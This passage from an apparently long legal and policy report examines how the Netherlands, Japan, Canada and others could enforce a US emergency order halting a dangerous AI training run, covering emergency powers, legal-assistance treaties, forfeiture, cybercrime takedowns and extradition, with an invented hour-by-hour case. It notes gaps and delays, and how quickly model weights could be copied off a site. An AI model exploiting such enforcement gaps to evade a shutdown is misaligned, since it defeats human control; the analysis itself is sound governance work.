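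Local emergency law is a better fit. Article 175 of the Dutch Municipalities Act lets a mayor give any order needed to limit danger when there is serious fear of a disaster, and the order can override any rule except those in the constitution. If the disaster would spread beyond one municipality, the power passes to the chair of the safety region, one of 25 bodies that coordinate emergency services. Officials can carry out the order themselves if the operator refuses, and an administrative judge can suspend the order at short notice.

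These powers can work quickly. On the afternoon of Sunday 15 March 2020, Dutch ministers announced that bars and restaurants must close at six that evening, and the safety regions then gave the closure legal force through emergency ordinances. But people understood how an infection spreads in a bar, and no Dutch court has decided whether software whose damage might appear on another continent counts as a disaster threatening the region.

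Japan has fewer options. Its constitution contains no general emergency power, and its 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but sets no penalties. A second law from 2025, on active cyber defence, lets specially designated police officers stop an attack themselves or order the computer's administrator to stop it, usually with an independent commission's approval. These powers would help if the model at the Japanese site were attacking other machines, but not if it were only training.

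Japanese police also have a general power to order the person in charge of something dangerous to prevent imminent harm. The statute's examples include explosions, mad dogs and runaway horses. A police chief might try to use this power to stop a dangerous training run, but could not be sure a court would accept it. The government would probably start with a formal, non-binding request. Japanese companies usually comply with such requests, and an operator that does other business with the government would have good reason to.

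| Power | Who decides | Likely speed | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel clause, UK (proposed) | Secretary of State | Hours, once regulations exist | Only if a released system has caused the emergency |
| National security direction, UK (in the Bill) | Secretary of State | Hours to days | Perhaps |
| Civil Contingencies Act, UK | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a minister | Hours to a day | Yes, if Britain is threatened |
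| Article 93, EU AI Act | European Commission | Weeks, or days if urgent | Doubtful before release |
| Municipalities Act, Netherlands | Mayor or safety region chair | Hours | Probably, but untested |
| Police powers, Japan | Police | Hours | Doubtful unless the system is attacking others |
| Emergencies Act, Canada | Federal cabinet | A day or two | Probably, if the event counts as an accident |

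The speeds are estimates for a government that already accepts the evidence.

### The precedent of chip-equipment licensing

When allies have more time, they can match each other's export licensing rules. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American companies make many of these machines, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon also make essential equipment. Without matching rules, Chinese factories could have bought from these companies instead.

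The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 after months of talks but published no text. Each then wrote its own rules. Japan announced a list of 23 types of equipment on 31 March, invited public comments, issued the final rule in May and put it into force on 23 July. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. Those two dates were 289 and 329 days after the American announcement.

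The rules also differed in substance. Washington named China and generally presumed that it would refuse licences for the most advanced factories. Japan and the Netherlands did not single out any country. Japan required licences for every destination but made them easier to get for 42 friendly countries and territories, while the Dutch assessed applications case by case. The United States also barred its citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, a rule neither ally copied. American controls on ASML's machines went further in October 2023, and the Dutch did not take over licensing for two of the older models until September 2024.

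Large amounts of equipment can be shipped while allies draft their rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was largely filling older orders, so the increase does not prove that buyers rushed to beat the deadline.

Japan spent about 16 of its 41 weeks reaching the understanding and the other 25 on drafting, consultation and notice. In an emergency, those 25 weeks could shrink to days, since Japan and the Netherlands both acted under existing export laws. The negotiation is harder to shorten, because governments were arguing about whose companies would lose sales. Dutch licensing, like the American export controls, covers only transfers, so the Dutch government would need another power to stop the run.

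### Joint emergency declarations

Allies might instead declare an emergency together and leave each government to act on it. The World Health Organization has such a system. On 30 January 2020 its director-general declared Covid-19 a public health emergency of international concern, a week after his expert committee had split over whether he should. The declaration let him issue recommendations, which the International Health Regulations define as non-binding advice.

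Governments responded differently to the WHO's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020. The WHO advised against restricting travel, but the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Italy imposed a national lockdown on 9 March, and Britain did so on 23 March, more than seven weeks after the declaration.

The WHO's members later added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", in force since 19 September 2025. It applies when a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies, so that countries need to act together quickly. The director-general can declare this higher level, but his recommendations remain advice. The United States rejected the amendments that created it before they took effect.

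A declaration can do more if domestic law refers to it. In 2009 several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared an influenza pandemic. A Dutch or Japanese statute could similarly treat a joint AI declaration as establishing the emergency, so that the minister would only have to decide what to stop.

### The invented case, hour by hour

Suppose Washington issues its halt order at 10:00 on a summer weekday, when it is 16:00 in the Netherlands and 23:00 in Japan. The table assumes that American officials hand over usable evidence within an hour, that both allies find it convincing, that local companies operate the sites, and that neither ally has prepared an order in advance. The hours are estimates rather than results from an exercise.

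| Hours after the US order | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Officials take the call and locate the site | Duty officers wake senior officials |
| 2 to 8 | Technical staff check the evidence; ministers meet | Ministries settle who is in charge |
| 8 to 12 | The safety region's chair signs the order and police deliver it | Offices open and officials ask the operator to stop |
| 12 to 18 | The operator shuts down, or officials cut the power | The operator consults its lawyers and probably agrees |
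| After 18 | The operator may ask a judge to suspend the order | If it has refused, police try an untested power or the government seeks a new law |

On these assumptions, the Dutch site stops about 14 hours after the American order and the Japanese site after about 18. The Dutch figure could plausibly range from six hours to three days, depending mostly on how long officials take to believe the evidence. The Japanese figure depends on the operator, and a refusal could add weeks. Orders prepared in advance and duty officers who know each other might cut both delays to three or four hours.

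If the cloud company is English and the Bill has become law, a British minister might be able to give its London headquarters a national security direction to stop serving the developer at both foreign sites. Britain would not have to wait for the Dutch and Japanese governments, though both might resent a British minister cutting off the developer's computing on their territory.

Even the faster orders leave time to copy a model's weights off the site. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under half an hour. Each ally should therefore ask the operator, in its first telephone call, to cut the site's outside network connections while officials work on the order. The run could continue for a few hours, but the weights would stay in the building, and the operator could reconnect the site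 if the alarm proved false.

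## What mutual legal assistance treaties can and cannot do

Matching orders depend on an official willing to use a domestic power in a new way. Prosecutors can also use an older channel, mutual legal assistance treaties, which oblige the other state to help unless it has a reason to refuse that the treaty lists. The United States has such treaties with Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They were written to gather evidence for criminal trials, and a request usually takes months.

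### The path of a request

Suppose a US prosecutor wants records from the Japanese data centre in the invented case. She sends a draft request to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the American "central authority", which is the office that sends and receives such requests for the country. Under the *Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* on mutual legal assistance, in force since 2006, Japan's central authorities are the Minister of Justice and the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police.

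An American request to Japan must normally be in writing and in Japanese. It must include the facts, the text of the American law involved and the purpose of the help. A request for a search should also describe the place and the items precisely. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* strongly recommends that American officials first talk informally to the legal attaché at the Japanese embassy. The central authority in Tokyo then checks the request and passes it to prosecutors or police, who need a warrant from a Japanese judge to carry out a search. The evidence returns through the same offices.

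The treaty requires Japan to act "promptly" but sets no deadline. The President's Review Group, a panel that examined US surveillance in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks, found that requests to the United States for electronic records took about ten months on average. The Office of International Affairs reviewed each request, then a local US Attorney's office reviewed it again and handled it alongside its own cases. A Council of Europe committee's assessment in 2013 and 2014 gave a range of six to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*.

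Those figures are old, and neither measures requests to Japan, but more recent accounts do not suggest that the queues have gone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says the department's international office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand". The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025*, from the EU police agency Europol, adds that mutual legal assistance was not originally designed for electronic evidence. Officials can move an urgent request to the front of the queue, so ten months is a poor forecast for an AI emergency, though it does show how slowly the system runs when nobody expedites a request.

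### Why a halt order does not fit

The main problem is that the treaties are for criminal cases, and faster processing would not change that. The Japanese treaty covers "investigations, prosecutions and other proceedings in criminal matters". A halt order from the Secretary of Homeland Security is an administrative measure to prevent harm, and it may be addressed to a company that nobody suspects of a crime. The *Treaty Between Japan and Canada on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* and the *Agreement between the European Union and Japan on mutual legal assistance* have the same limit, so a Canadian or Dutch halt order would face the same problem in Japan.

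Administrative agencies get some help. Japan will assist an agency's investigation of suspected criminal conduct if the US Attorney General, or an official acting for him, certifies that the agency has legal authority to investigate and that the evidence will be used in a criminal matter. The US-EU agreement, signed in 2003 and in force since 2010, has a similar clause. According to the State Department's analysis, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement with the European Union* (2006), the clause covers an agency investigating "with a view to criminal prosecution" or referral to prosecutors. An agency that expects that "no prosecution or referral will take place" gets no assistance under the agreement.

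The clause requires European authorities to help a US federal agency even if the agency is also pursuing other sanctions or later decides not to refer the case. Homeland Security could therefore ask the Dutch for records while it considered whether a developer had committed a crime, but it would receive only records.

The Japanese treaty does not list stopping a computation as a type of assistance. Most of the types it lists concern finding, examining or handing over people and evidence. The last is a catch-all for any other help that Japanese law permits and the two central authorities agree on. A US request for a shutdown under that provision would still need a criminal case behind it and a Japanese law that allowed the shutdown. Japan's *Act on International Assistance in Investigation and Other Related Matters* (1980), which governs this work, defines assistance as providing evidence.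 If another Japanese law allowed officials to stop the run, they could use it without a treaty request.

### When defying the order is a crime

Mutual legal assistance would be easier to obtain if Congress made it a crime to defy a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, relies on daily penalties that look civil rather than criminal, whereas the Sanders and Casar bills provide for prison. Even without a new offence, prosecutors might be able to bring charges. Wilfully breaking export controls is a crime, as is lying to federal officials about whether a run has stopped. Defying a shutdown ordered by a federal judge could be criminal contempt.

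Once a criminal case is open, Japan has a duty to help. Its police could question the site's staff, collect access logs and search the building. They could also seize servers as evidence, since the treaty covers "articles of evidence" as well as documents. Seizing the servers would shut them down, so this is the most direct way legal assistance could stop a training run.

A Japanese judge would probably ask why the police needed the machines themselves. Since the early 2010s, Japanese officers have been able to copy data instead of taking the equipment, and a copy of the logs and weights would normally be enough for a trial. Taking tens of thousands of chips to prove that they were running would look like an attempt to shut them down. The treaty lets officers destroy items during an examination for purposes such as opening a sealed device, but this would not justify destroying a cluster to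 end a run.

Under a rule known as dual criminality, Japan can also refuse any step that needs a warrant if the conduct would not be a crime under Japanese law. It can refuse if helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Before refusing on either ground, Japanese officials must consult the Americans about whether Japan could help subject to conditions.

Under the US-EU agreement, the receiving state may also use evidence gathered this way outside the courtroom, for "preventing an immediate and serious threat to its public security". If Dutch police found logs showing that the developer had sent the weights to a fourth site, US officials could act on that without asking for further permission.

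### Freezing and forfeiting the machines

Courts do enforce one type of foreign governmental order, despite the public-law rule. Through treaties originally aimed at drug money, states have agreed to help each other confiscate the proceeds of crime and the tools used to commit it, which lawyers call instrumentalities.

In the United States, section 2467 of title 28 of the US Code, enacted in 2000, lets a federal court enforce a foreign government's forfeiture judgment if the Attorney General certifies that this is in the interest of justice. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Federal Statute Relating to Foreign Judgments* stresses that the statute is narrow. The judgment must come from a country that has joined the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking or has a forfeiture treaty with the United States. The text, reproduced in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, also requires a "final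 order", which might take years to obtain.

Courts can freeze the property in the meantime. In 2010, in a case about assets sought by Brazil, an appeals court in Washington ruled that American judges could do so only after a foreign court had ordered forfeiture. Congress reversed that result within months by passing the *Preserving Foreign Criminal Assets for Forfeiture Act of 2010*, which lets a judge freeze the property before the foreign proceedings begin.

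Section 2467 applies only to foreign orders sent to the United States for enforcement, so it might help Japan against a site in Virginia. For an American order against a site in Japan, the US treaty with Japan provides that each side will assist in forfeiture "to the extent permitted by its laws", which may include temporarily immobilising the property.

Governments have used this type of cooperation to seize large physical objects. In April 2022 a US court issued a warrant for the *Amadea*, a superyacht that had just docked in Fiji. American officials linked it to a sanctioned Russian businessman. A Fijian court registered the warrant about three weeks later, and American officials sailed the yacht away in June after an appeal failed.

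Chips and servers are physical property too, and if defying the halt order is a crime, the machines running the forbidden job are arguably tools of that crime. But they could be forfeited only if the American statute that creates the offence allows forfeiture of such tools and Japanese law allows it for comparable conduct. The developer in the invented case also only rents the machines. The cloud company that owns them may have done nothing wrong, and courts generally protect innocent owners.

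A freeze may also leave the run going. These orders are meant to keep property available until a court decides who gets it, so they typically forbid the owner to sell or move it. Servers under such an order could still compute. To stop the run, the order would have to place the machines in the custody of an official who switched them off, as the Fijian order in effect did with the yacht. Even if a court moved as fast as Fiji's, the run would continue for three weeks. Forfeiture is more promising for keeping the cluster from being used again after someone else has stopped the run.

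### Faster channels for data

Because the ordinary route is so slow, governments have created several faster ones for electronic evidence. The oldest is part of the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have joined. Each party must keep a contact point on duty at all hours. An American officer can call the Japanese contact and ask the police to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the United States prepares a formal request.

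The convention's Second Additional Protocol, opened for signature in 2022, would go further by letting authorities obtain subscriber details directly from a provider abroad and by creating an emergency procedure for a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". An AI emergency could meet that definition. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and Japan and Serbia were the first two, in 2023.

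The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, allows the United States to sign agreements that let each side's authorities send orders for data directly to the other side's companies. It has agreements in force with Britain and Australia. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which American prosecutors cannot use, works similarly among member states. A Dutch prosecutor, for example, can order a provider based in Ireland to hand over data, usually without involving an Irish court.

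| Channel | Time limit | Status | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention 24/7 network | None fixed; contacts on duty at all hours | In operation | Preserved data, advice, help locating suspects |
| Second Additional Protocol | Up to 45 days to serve an order, then 20 for subscriber details or 45 for traffic data; faster in emergencies | Still short of five ratifications in 2025 | Subscriber details, traffic data and, in emergencies, stored content |
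| CLOUD Act agreements | Set in each order | In force with the UK since 2022 and Australia since 2024 | Communications and stored data |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies since 18 August 2026 | Electronic evidence held by service providers |

Companies can move faster still when they cooperate. After the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, French investigators asked through the FBI for the contents of two suspects' email accounts. Microsoft checked the request and supplied the contents in about 45 minutes, under a US rule that allows disclosure in life-threatening emergencies.

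None of these channels would stop a training run. They only allow data to be copied or kept from deletion. A preservation request could even be awkward, because it tells the operator to keep the model's weights when the issuing state would rather have them locked away. The channels are still worth using in the first hour, because access logs could show who controls the run and whether anyone has copied the weights, which is evidence ministers need for a matching order. A duty officer in Tokyo also knows which Japanese official to contact, even at night.

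### Cooperation between regulators

Financial regulators have partly removed the need for a criminal case. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for stock-market regulators, adopted a memorandum under which its members help each other investigate insider dealing, market manipulation and similar misconduct. About 130 authorities have signed it. A regulator can ask a foreign counterpart for bank records, trading records or a witness statement to use in an administrative case, and the counterpart may not refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country. Members made 56 requests in 2003 and several thousand a year by the late 2010s.

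The IOSCO memorandum is not legally binding. It works because regulators must show that they have the necessary powers before they can sign, and because each expects to need help from the others. In 2016 IOSCO added an enhanced version that includes help with freezing assets if the law of the regulator receiving the request permits it. This is the closest regulators have come to halting activity on one another's behalf, and even then the regulator receiving the request uses its own powers.

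AI has no equivalent. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes that compare testing methods, but most of these institutes cannot compel a company to hand over documents, so they have little to exchange. A network of regulators with inspection powers could do for AI companies roughly what IOSCO's members do for brokers. Britain may soon have such powers under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. However, Telecompaper reports that the October limits on sharing information abroad do not include Japan among the permitted recipients. A British regulator that learned something alarming from the English cloud company could tell the Netherlands, Canada and the United States but not Japan, where one of the sites is. The warning would have to go through the police or intelligence services, or through the United States if the final rules allow the Americans to pass it on.

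### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Police forces have shut down computers in many countries at once. The best-known example is the operation against Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In the last week of January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of the several hundred servers around the world that ran the network. US officials counted more than 1.6 million infected machines. Investigators redirected those machines to police-controlled servers, and in April they sent out an update that removed the malware.

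The Emotet seizures took days, but the German investigation had begun in August 2018, almost two and a half years earlier. Investigators spent that time secretly mapping the servers and agreeing on a common date for the seizures. Emotet was back by November 2021, when other criminals' malware began installing it again.

Operation Endgame, a series of actions against similar networks, has been larger. In May 2024 police made four arrests and took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries. Europol coordinated the work and held more than 50 calls with the countries involved beforehand. The operation took down about 300 servers in May 2025 and more than 1,000 that November.

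Planners of an AI halt could copy some of this. In both operations, police in each country could act on domestic warrants instead of enforcing another country's order, because running malware is a crime almost everywhere. Joint investigation teams, which the US-EU agreement expressly allows, make this easier because a Dutch member, for example, can ask Dutch authorities for a search without waiting for a formal American request. A halt would also avoid most of the preparation time, since a large training cluster is hard to hide and its address may already be on file.

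The legal side is less encouraging, because training a model for a paying customer is lawful in most countries. The Dutch officer on the joint team would need to find a Dutch offence before she could ask for a warrant. Emotet's operators also did not go to court to get their servers back, as a data centre company could.

### The servers in Japan

Suppose, in the invented case, that the developer has ignored the halt order, the Virginia site is offline, and training continues at the Japanese site. A US prosecutor opens a criminal case and asks Tokyo to search the site and seize the servers. The times below are estimates that assume both governments treat the request as their top priority.

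| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI attaché in Tokyo and the 24/7 contacts alert Japanese police | 1 to 3 hours | Operator told to preserve logs and weights |
| Washington drafts the request and translates it | 1 to 2 days | Formal request reaches Tokyo |
| Japan's central authority looks for a matching Japanese offence | A day to several weeks | Approval, conditions or refusal |
| A judge considers warrants and police search the site | 1 to 3 days | Copies of data, or seized machines |

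The fastest plausible total is about three days, compared with roughly 18 hours for the informal request to the operator described earlier. The outcome depends on the third step. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and disobeying an American official is not a crime in Japan. If the model is only training, the central authority would probably offer voluntary help instead of seeking warrants. The operator might then hand over its logs but continue the run.

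The answer would change if the model had broken into other companies' computers. Japanese law on unauthorised access would then probably apply, at least to people who knowingly let the attack go on. The judge would have an offence to name in the warrant, and the police would have a reason to seize the machines the attack was coming from. If some of the victims were in Japan, the police could open their own case that morning without waiting for the American request.

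## Extraditing developers who defy the order

Legal assistance might bring American prosecutors the logs from a Japanese data centre, but the person who controls the training run may live in a third country. Extradition could put that person on trial in the United States, but it is poorly suited to emergencies. The conduct usually has to be a crime in both countries, and a person who fights the request can often delay surrender for years.

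### From arrest to surrender

The United States has extradition treaties with Canada, Britain, France and Japan. Canada's procedure is fairly typical, and it would apply to the engineer in Toronto. In an urgent case, the United States asks for a provisional arrest before assembling its evidence. Canada's justice minister authorises the application and a judge issues a warrant, which can happen quickly. A Vancouver judge signed the warrant for Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, on 30 November 2018, and officers arrested her the next day as she changed planes.

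The United States then has 60 days to send a formal request with a summary of its evidence, and the minister has 30 more days to let the case proceed. At the committal hearing, a judge asks whether the evidence would justify a trial if the conduct had happened in Canada. If it would, the minister has 90 days to decide whether to surrender the person, and can extend that deadline. The person can appeal against the judge's ruling and challenge the minister's decision.

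Other allies also divide extradition decisions between courts and ministers. Japan sends every case to the Tokyo High Court, which has two months to rule if the person is in custody.

### What a request must satisfy

The American extradition treaties with these four countries require an offence to carry a prison term of about a year or more in both countries. The daily fines in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not meet that test, so prosecutors would need another charge.

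The treaties also exclude political offences such as treason and sedition, and some courts add violent crimes committed during an uprising. An engineer who kept a model running on principle would probably not qualify for this exception. Claims that the prosecution itself is political rarely succeed either. New Zealand's High Court rejected one for lack of evidence in *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2025). Politicians' remarks can make such claims easier to argue, though. Ten days after Meng's arrest, President Trump said he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal with China, and her lawyers later relied on the remark.

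Canada and Britain extradite their own citizens. Japan may refuse to, and France does refuse, although French courts can try French citizens for some crimes committed abroad. An American halt order could therefore have different consequences for two engineers in the same Paris office if only one is a French citizen.

Human rights can also block surrender. Canada's justice minister must refuse surrender that would be "unjust or oppressive", according to National Magazine's *Extradition ruling almost certain to be challenged*. British judges weigh the effect on family life, but since 2010 the consequences have had to be exceptionally serious to outweigh the public interest in extradition.

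Under the rule of specialty, the receiving state may try an extradited person only for the offences for which the other state agreed to surrender them. A prosecutor who has an engineer extradited from Canada to Virginia on a fraud charge cannot then add a charge of defying the halt order without Canada's consent.

### Is defiance a crime in allied countries?

American prosecutors would most likely charge a breach of export controls or of emergency economic powers. Wilful violations of either carry up to 20 years in prison, which easily meets the American side of the penalty test, but dual criminality would be harder to establish.

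Judges generally compare conduct rather than the names of offences. They imagine the accused doing the same thing in the judges' own country and ask whether it would be a crime there. In 1905 the Canadian judge Lyman Duff explained that they should also imagine the requesting country's relevant institutions in place, but not its law defining the crime.

It is unclear which side of Duff's line a halt order falls on, and no Canadian court has decided the point for an order of this type. If the order is part of the background, the judge imagines an engineer in Toronto defying a valid order from a Canadian official. Section 127 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order given under a statute, with a maximum of two years in prison, unless another law provides its own penalty. If the order is part of the American definition of the offence, the judge considers only the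 training of a model, which is legal in Canada.

| Country | Unlicensed export | Closest offence of disobeying an order | Match for training that sends nothing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Up to 10 years | Disobeying a lawful order, up to 2 years | Arguable |
| UK | Up to 10 years | Breach of emergency regulations, up to 3 months | Probably not, as the penalty is too low |
| France | Up to 5 years for goods with military uses | Refusing a prefect's emergency requisition, up to 6 months | Probably not, as the penalty is too low |
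| Japan | Up to 7 years, or 10 if linked to weapons of mass destruction | None in the AI law | No |

An export charge can support extradition only if the developer transferred something, such as weights sent from Virginia to another country, and the ally's own rules control that item. Such charges can succeed. French police arrested an Iranian engineer, Jalal Rohollahnejad, in Nice in February 2019 on American charges of illegally exporting equipment with military uses, and French judges approved his extradition. The French government then released him in March 2020, as Iran freed a French academic. Swiss law would probably have stopped the case much earlier, since it bars extradition for breaches of trade or economic policy measures.

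### Charging the cover-up or the lie

When the main charge has no equivalent in the other country's law, prosecutors can look for another offence in the same events. For example, the US accused Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the British engineering company Morgan Crucible, of fixing the prices of carbon products between 1989 and 2000 and of obstructing the US investigation. On 12 March 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite him on the price-fixing charge. According to LCCSA's *Ian Norris v United States* (2008), the Lords reasoned that price-fixing without aggravating features such as fraud or violence became a crime only when a section of the Enterprise Act 2002 took effect, after the alleged cartel had ended.

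The obstruction charges survived. According to ICLR's *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008), the Lords had to decide whether to transpose the place and the institutions when testing them. They did, treating interference with an American investigation as if it had been interference with a British one. WilmerHale's *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008) concluded that a cover-up can lead to extradition even when the conduct it concealed cannot.

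Norris then argued that extradition would severely damage his family life. The UK Supreme Court dismissed that appeal in February 2010, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010) reports, and he was extradited the next month, more than five years after his arrest. An American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

An engineer in London who openly defies a halt order may be harder to extradite than one who deletes the logs. If Parliament made defying a halt an offence, the new law would support extradition only for conduct after it came into force.

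Meng's case went further, because she allegedly lied to a private bank. On 22 August 2013 she met an HSBC representative in Hong Kong. American prosecutors said she misled the bank about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company doing business in Iran, and so exposed HSBC to penalties under US sanctions. They charged Huawei with breaking the sanctions, but charged Meng herself with bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit them, according to *Dodge affidavit in Meng case* (Dodge, 2022). Canada had lifted most of its own Iran sanctions in 2016, so an extradition request based on a sanctions charge would probably have failed.

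Her lawyers argued that it was nonetheless a sanctions case. They said HSBC had nothing to lose from the alleged lie without the American sanctions, and Canada had no such sanctions. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected this on 27 May 2020. She held that fraud in Canada requires dishonesty and a "corresponding deprivation". Lawfare explains that the deprivation need not be an actual loss. Holmes reasoned that the essence of the conduct was making false statements to a bank, and that American law was relevant only to why those statements put the bank at risk.

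Holmes accepted that some foreign laws, such as slavery laws, might be too offensive to be considered even as background. In a passage quoted in WorldECR's *Meng loses first hurdle of extradition case on ‘double-criminality’ argument*, she said economic sanctions were not among them. A Canadian judge would presumably also be willing to consider a halt order issued for public safety as background.

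The ruling did not send Meng to New York. Her lawyers had other arguments, including some about how border officers questioned her at the airport, and Holmes was still considering the case when American prosecutors agreed on 24 September 2021 to defer the charges. Meng flew home that day, 1,028 days after her arrest. China released Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, two Canadians it had detained shortly after the arrest.

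### Fifteen years of appeals

Kim Dotcom founded Megaupload, a file-sharing site that American prosecutors accuse of copyright crime on a huge scale. New Zealand police arrested him near Auckland on 20 January 2012, at the request of the United States. The courts there took until 2020 to settle whether he was eligible for extradition. New Zealand's Supreme Court found him eligible on 12 of the 13 charges, but not on the charge of conspiracy to launder money.

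The justice minister did not order Dotcom's surrender until 12 August 2024, according to the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026). An American expert had told him that Dotcom, then 50, could expect 30 to 150 years in prison. The minister estimated the equivalent New Zealand sentence at 12 to 15 years, but decided that the gap would not "shock the conscience" of properly informed New Zealanders.

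Dotcom lost in the High Court in September 2025 and in the Court of Appeal on 1 July 2026. He has since applied to the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026). George News' *Why the Case Against Kim Dotcom Should Be Reconsidered* (2026), an article by a friend campaigning for him, suggests he was still in New Zealand on 12 October. No American jury has heard the case, nearly fifteen years after the arrest.

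Three of his co-accused resolved their cases sooner by pleading guilty. Andrus Nomm, whom Dutch police arrested in the same month, agreed to go to the United States, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Mathias Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk resisted extradition for a decade, then offered in 2022 to plead guilty to equivalent offences in New Zealand. A judge sentenced them in June 2023 to about two and a half years each. If an ally has a matching crime in its own law, prosecuting a developer there can be much quicker than extradition.

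Dotcom's wealth and persistence make his case unusual, but long waits are fairly common. In May 2024, Singapore arrested Wang Yunhe, a Chinese national accused of running malware on millions of home computers. He was still in custody awaiting his extradition hearing in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*. Delay can also defeat a request. In 2026, New Zealand's Supreme Court refused to surrender a man to Australia over an alleged assault in 2014 because so much time had passed, as NZ Lawyer's *Supreme Court finds man ineligible for surrender under Extradition Act* reports.

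### The European Arrest Warrant

EU members replaced extradition among themselves with a faster system in 2004. A judge or independent prosecutor in one member state issues a European Arrest Warrant, which courts in the others must generally carry out, and ministers have no say. Member states can no longer refuse simply because the person is their own citizen, though they may insist that a sentence be served at home.

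The court does not check dual criminality for 32 categories of offence, including sabotage and computer-related crime, provided the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the state that issued the warrant. If the Dutch parliament made defying a halt order a crime with such a sentence, and a Dutch prosecutor could fairly place it in one of those categories, a French court would not ask whether France had the same offence.

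Under a European arrest warrant, the court should decide within 10 days if the person consents to surrender and within 60 days of arrest if not, with up to 10 more days for the handover. Actual times are close to this. In 2024, surrender took an average of 24 days from arrest with consent and 57.65 days without, according to the European Commission's *European arrest warrant*. The Commission's *Replies to questionnaire on quantitative information on the practical operation* (2026) reports that some states still miss the deadlines and that judges refused more warrants on fundamental-rights grounds in 2024 than in 2023.

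These averages may overstate how well the system would work in an AI case. In the member states that gave a breakdown for 2023, 56 per cent of warrants concerned people who already had a sentence to serve, according to the European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2025). A first prosecution under a new AI law would raise more questions than those cases. The warrant also does not cover transfers to the United States, and the Netherlands would need France's consent to send the engineer on to Virginia.

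### The engineer in Toronto

Suppose Washington issues the halt order on Tuesday 6 July 2027 and the engineer refuses to stop the run. The treaty and Canadian law set the deadlines for the formal request and for the minister to let the case proceed. The other dates are estimates that assume both governments treat the case as urgent.

| Step | She consents | She contests |
|---|---|---|
| US charge and request for provisional arrest | 7 July 2027 | 7 July 2027 |
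| Arrest in Toronto | 8 July | 8 July |
| First court appearance | 9 July, when she waives extradition | 9 July, when she asks for bail |
| Formal request | Not needed | By 6 September 2027 |
| Minister lets the case proceed | Not needed | By 6 October 2027 |
| Judge rules on committal | Not needed | Spring 2028 |
| Minister orders surrender | Not needed | Summer 2028 |
| Appeals end | None | Late 2029 |
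| Arrival in the United States | About 14 July 2027 | Late 2029 or early 2030 |

The dates for a contested extradition are somewhat optimistic, since Meng's case lasted almost three years without a ruling on committal. The engineer would also give up the protection of specialty if she waived extradition, so her lawyer would probably want a deal with American prosecutors first.

Whether she can be extradited depends heavily on what else she did. If the developer told her to stop and she kept the run going, she was using its computers without permission. That is a crime in the allied countries, with a maximum sentence of ten years in Canada, so this would be the easiest case to win. If she exposed the cloud company to the risk of American penalties by falsely telling it that Washington had lifted the order, prosecutors could argue fraud, as in the Meng case. If she simply refused with her employer's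 full support, the case would rest on the untested argument about disobeying an order.

### What an arrest would do to the run

The training run would continue at the Dutch and Japanese sites after police arrested the engineer. Large runs need people to fix them, but perhaps not often. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, only three of 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work. At that rate, a run could continue unattended for a couple of weeks, and for longer if the engineer's colleagues looked after it.

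Police might not get her passwords either. New Zealand officers seized computers from Ortmann and van der Kolk in 2012, but litigation and encryption frustrated American attempts to analyse them until the two men made their deal a decade later. Megaupload went offline on the night of the arrests, but that was because the authorities had seized its domain names and servers.

An early arrest would still be useful if the engineer was about to copy the weights, restart a site that officials had shut down or move to a country without an extradition treaty. A judge who released her on bail could still forbid her to use computers or contact the project's staff. Canada could do this within two days, years before anyone decided whether to surrender her.

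### Does the threat work in advance?

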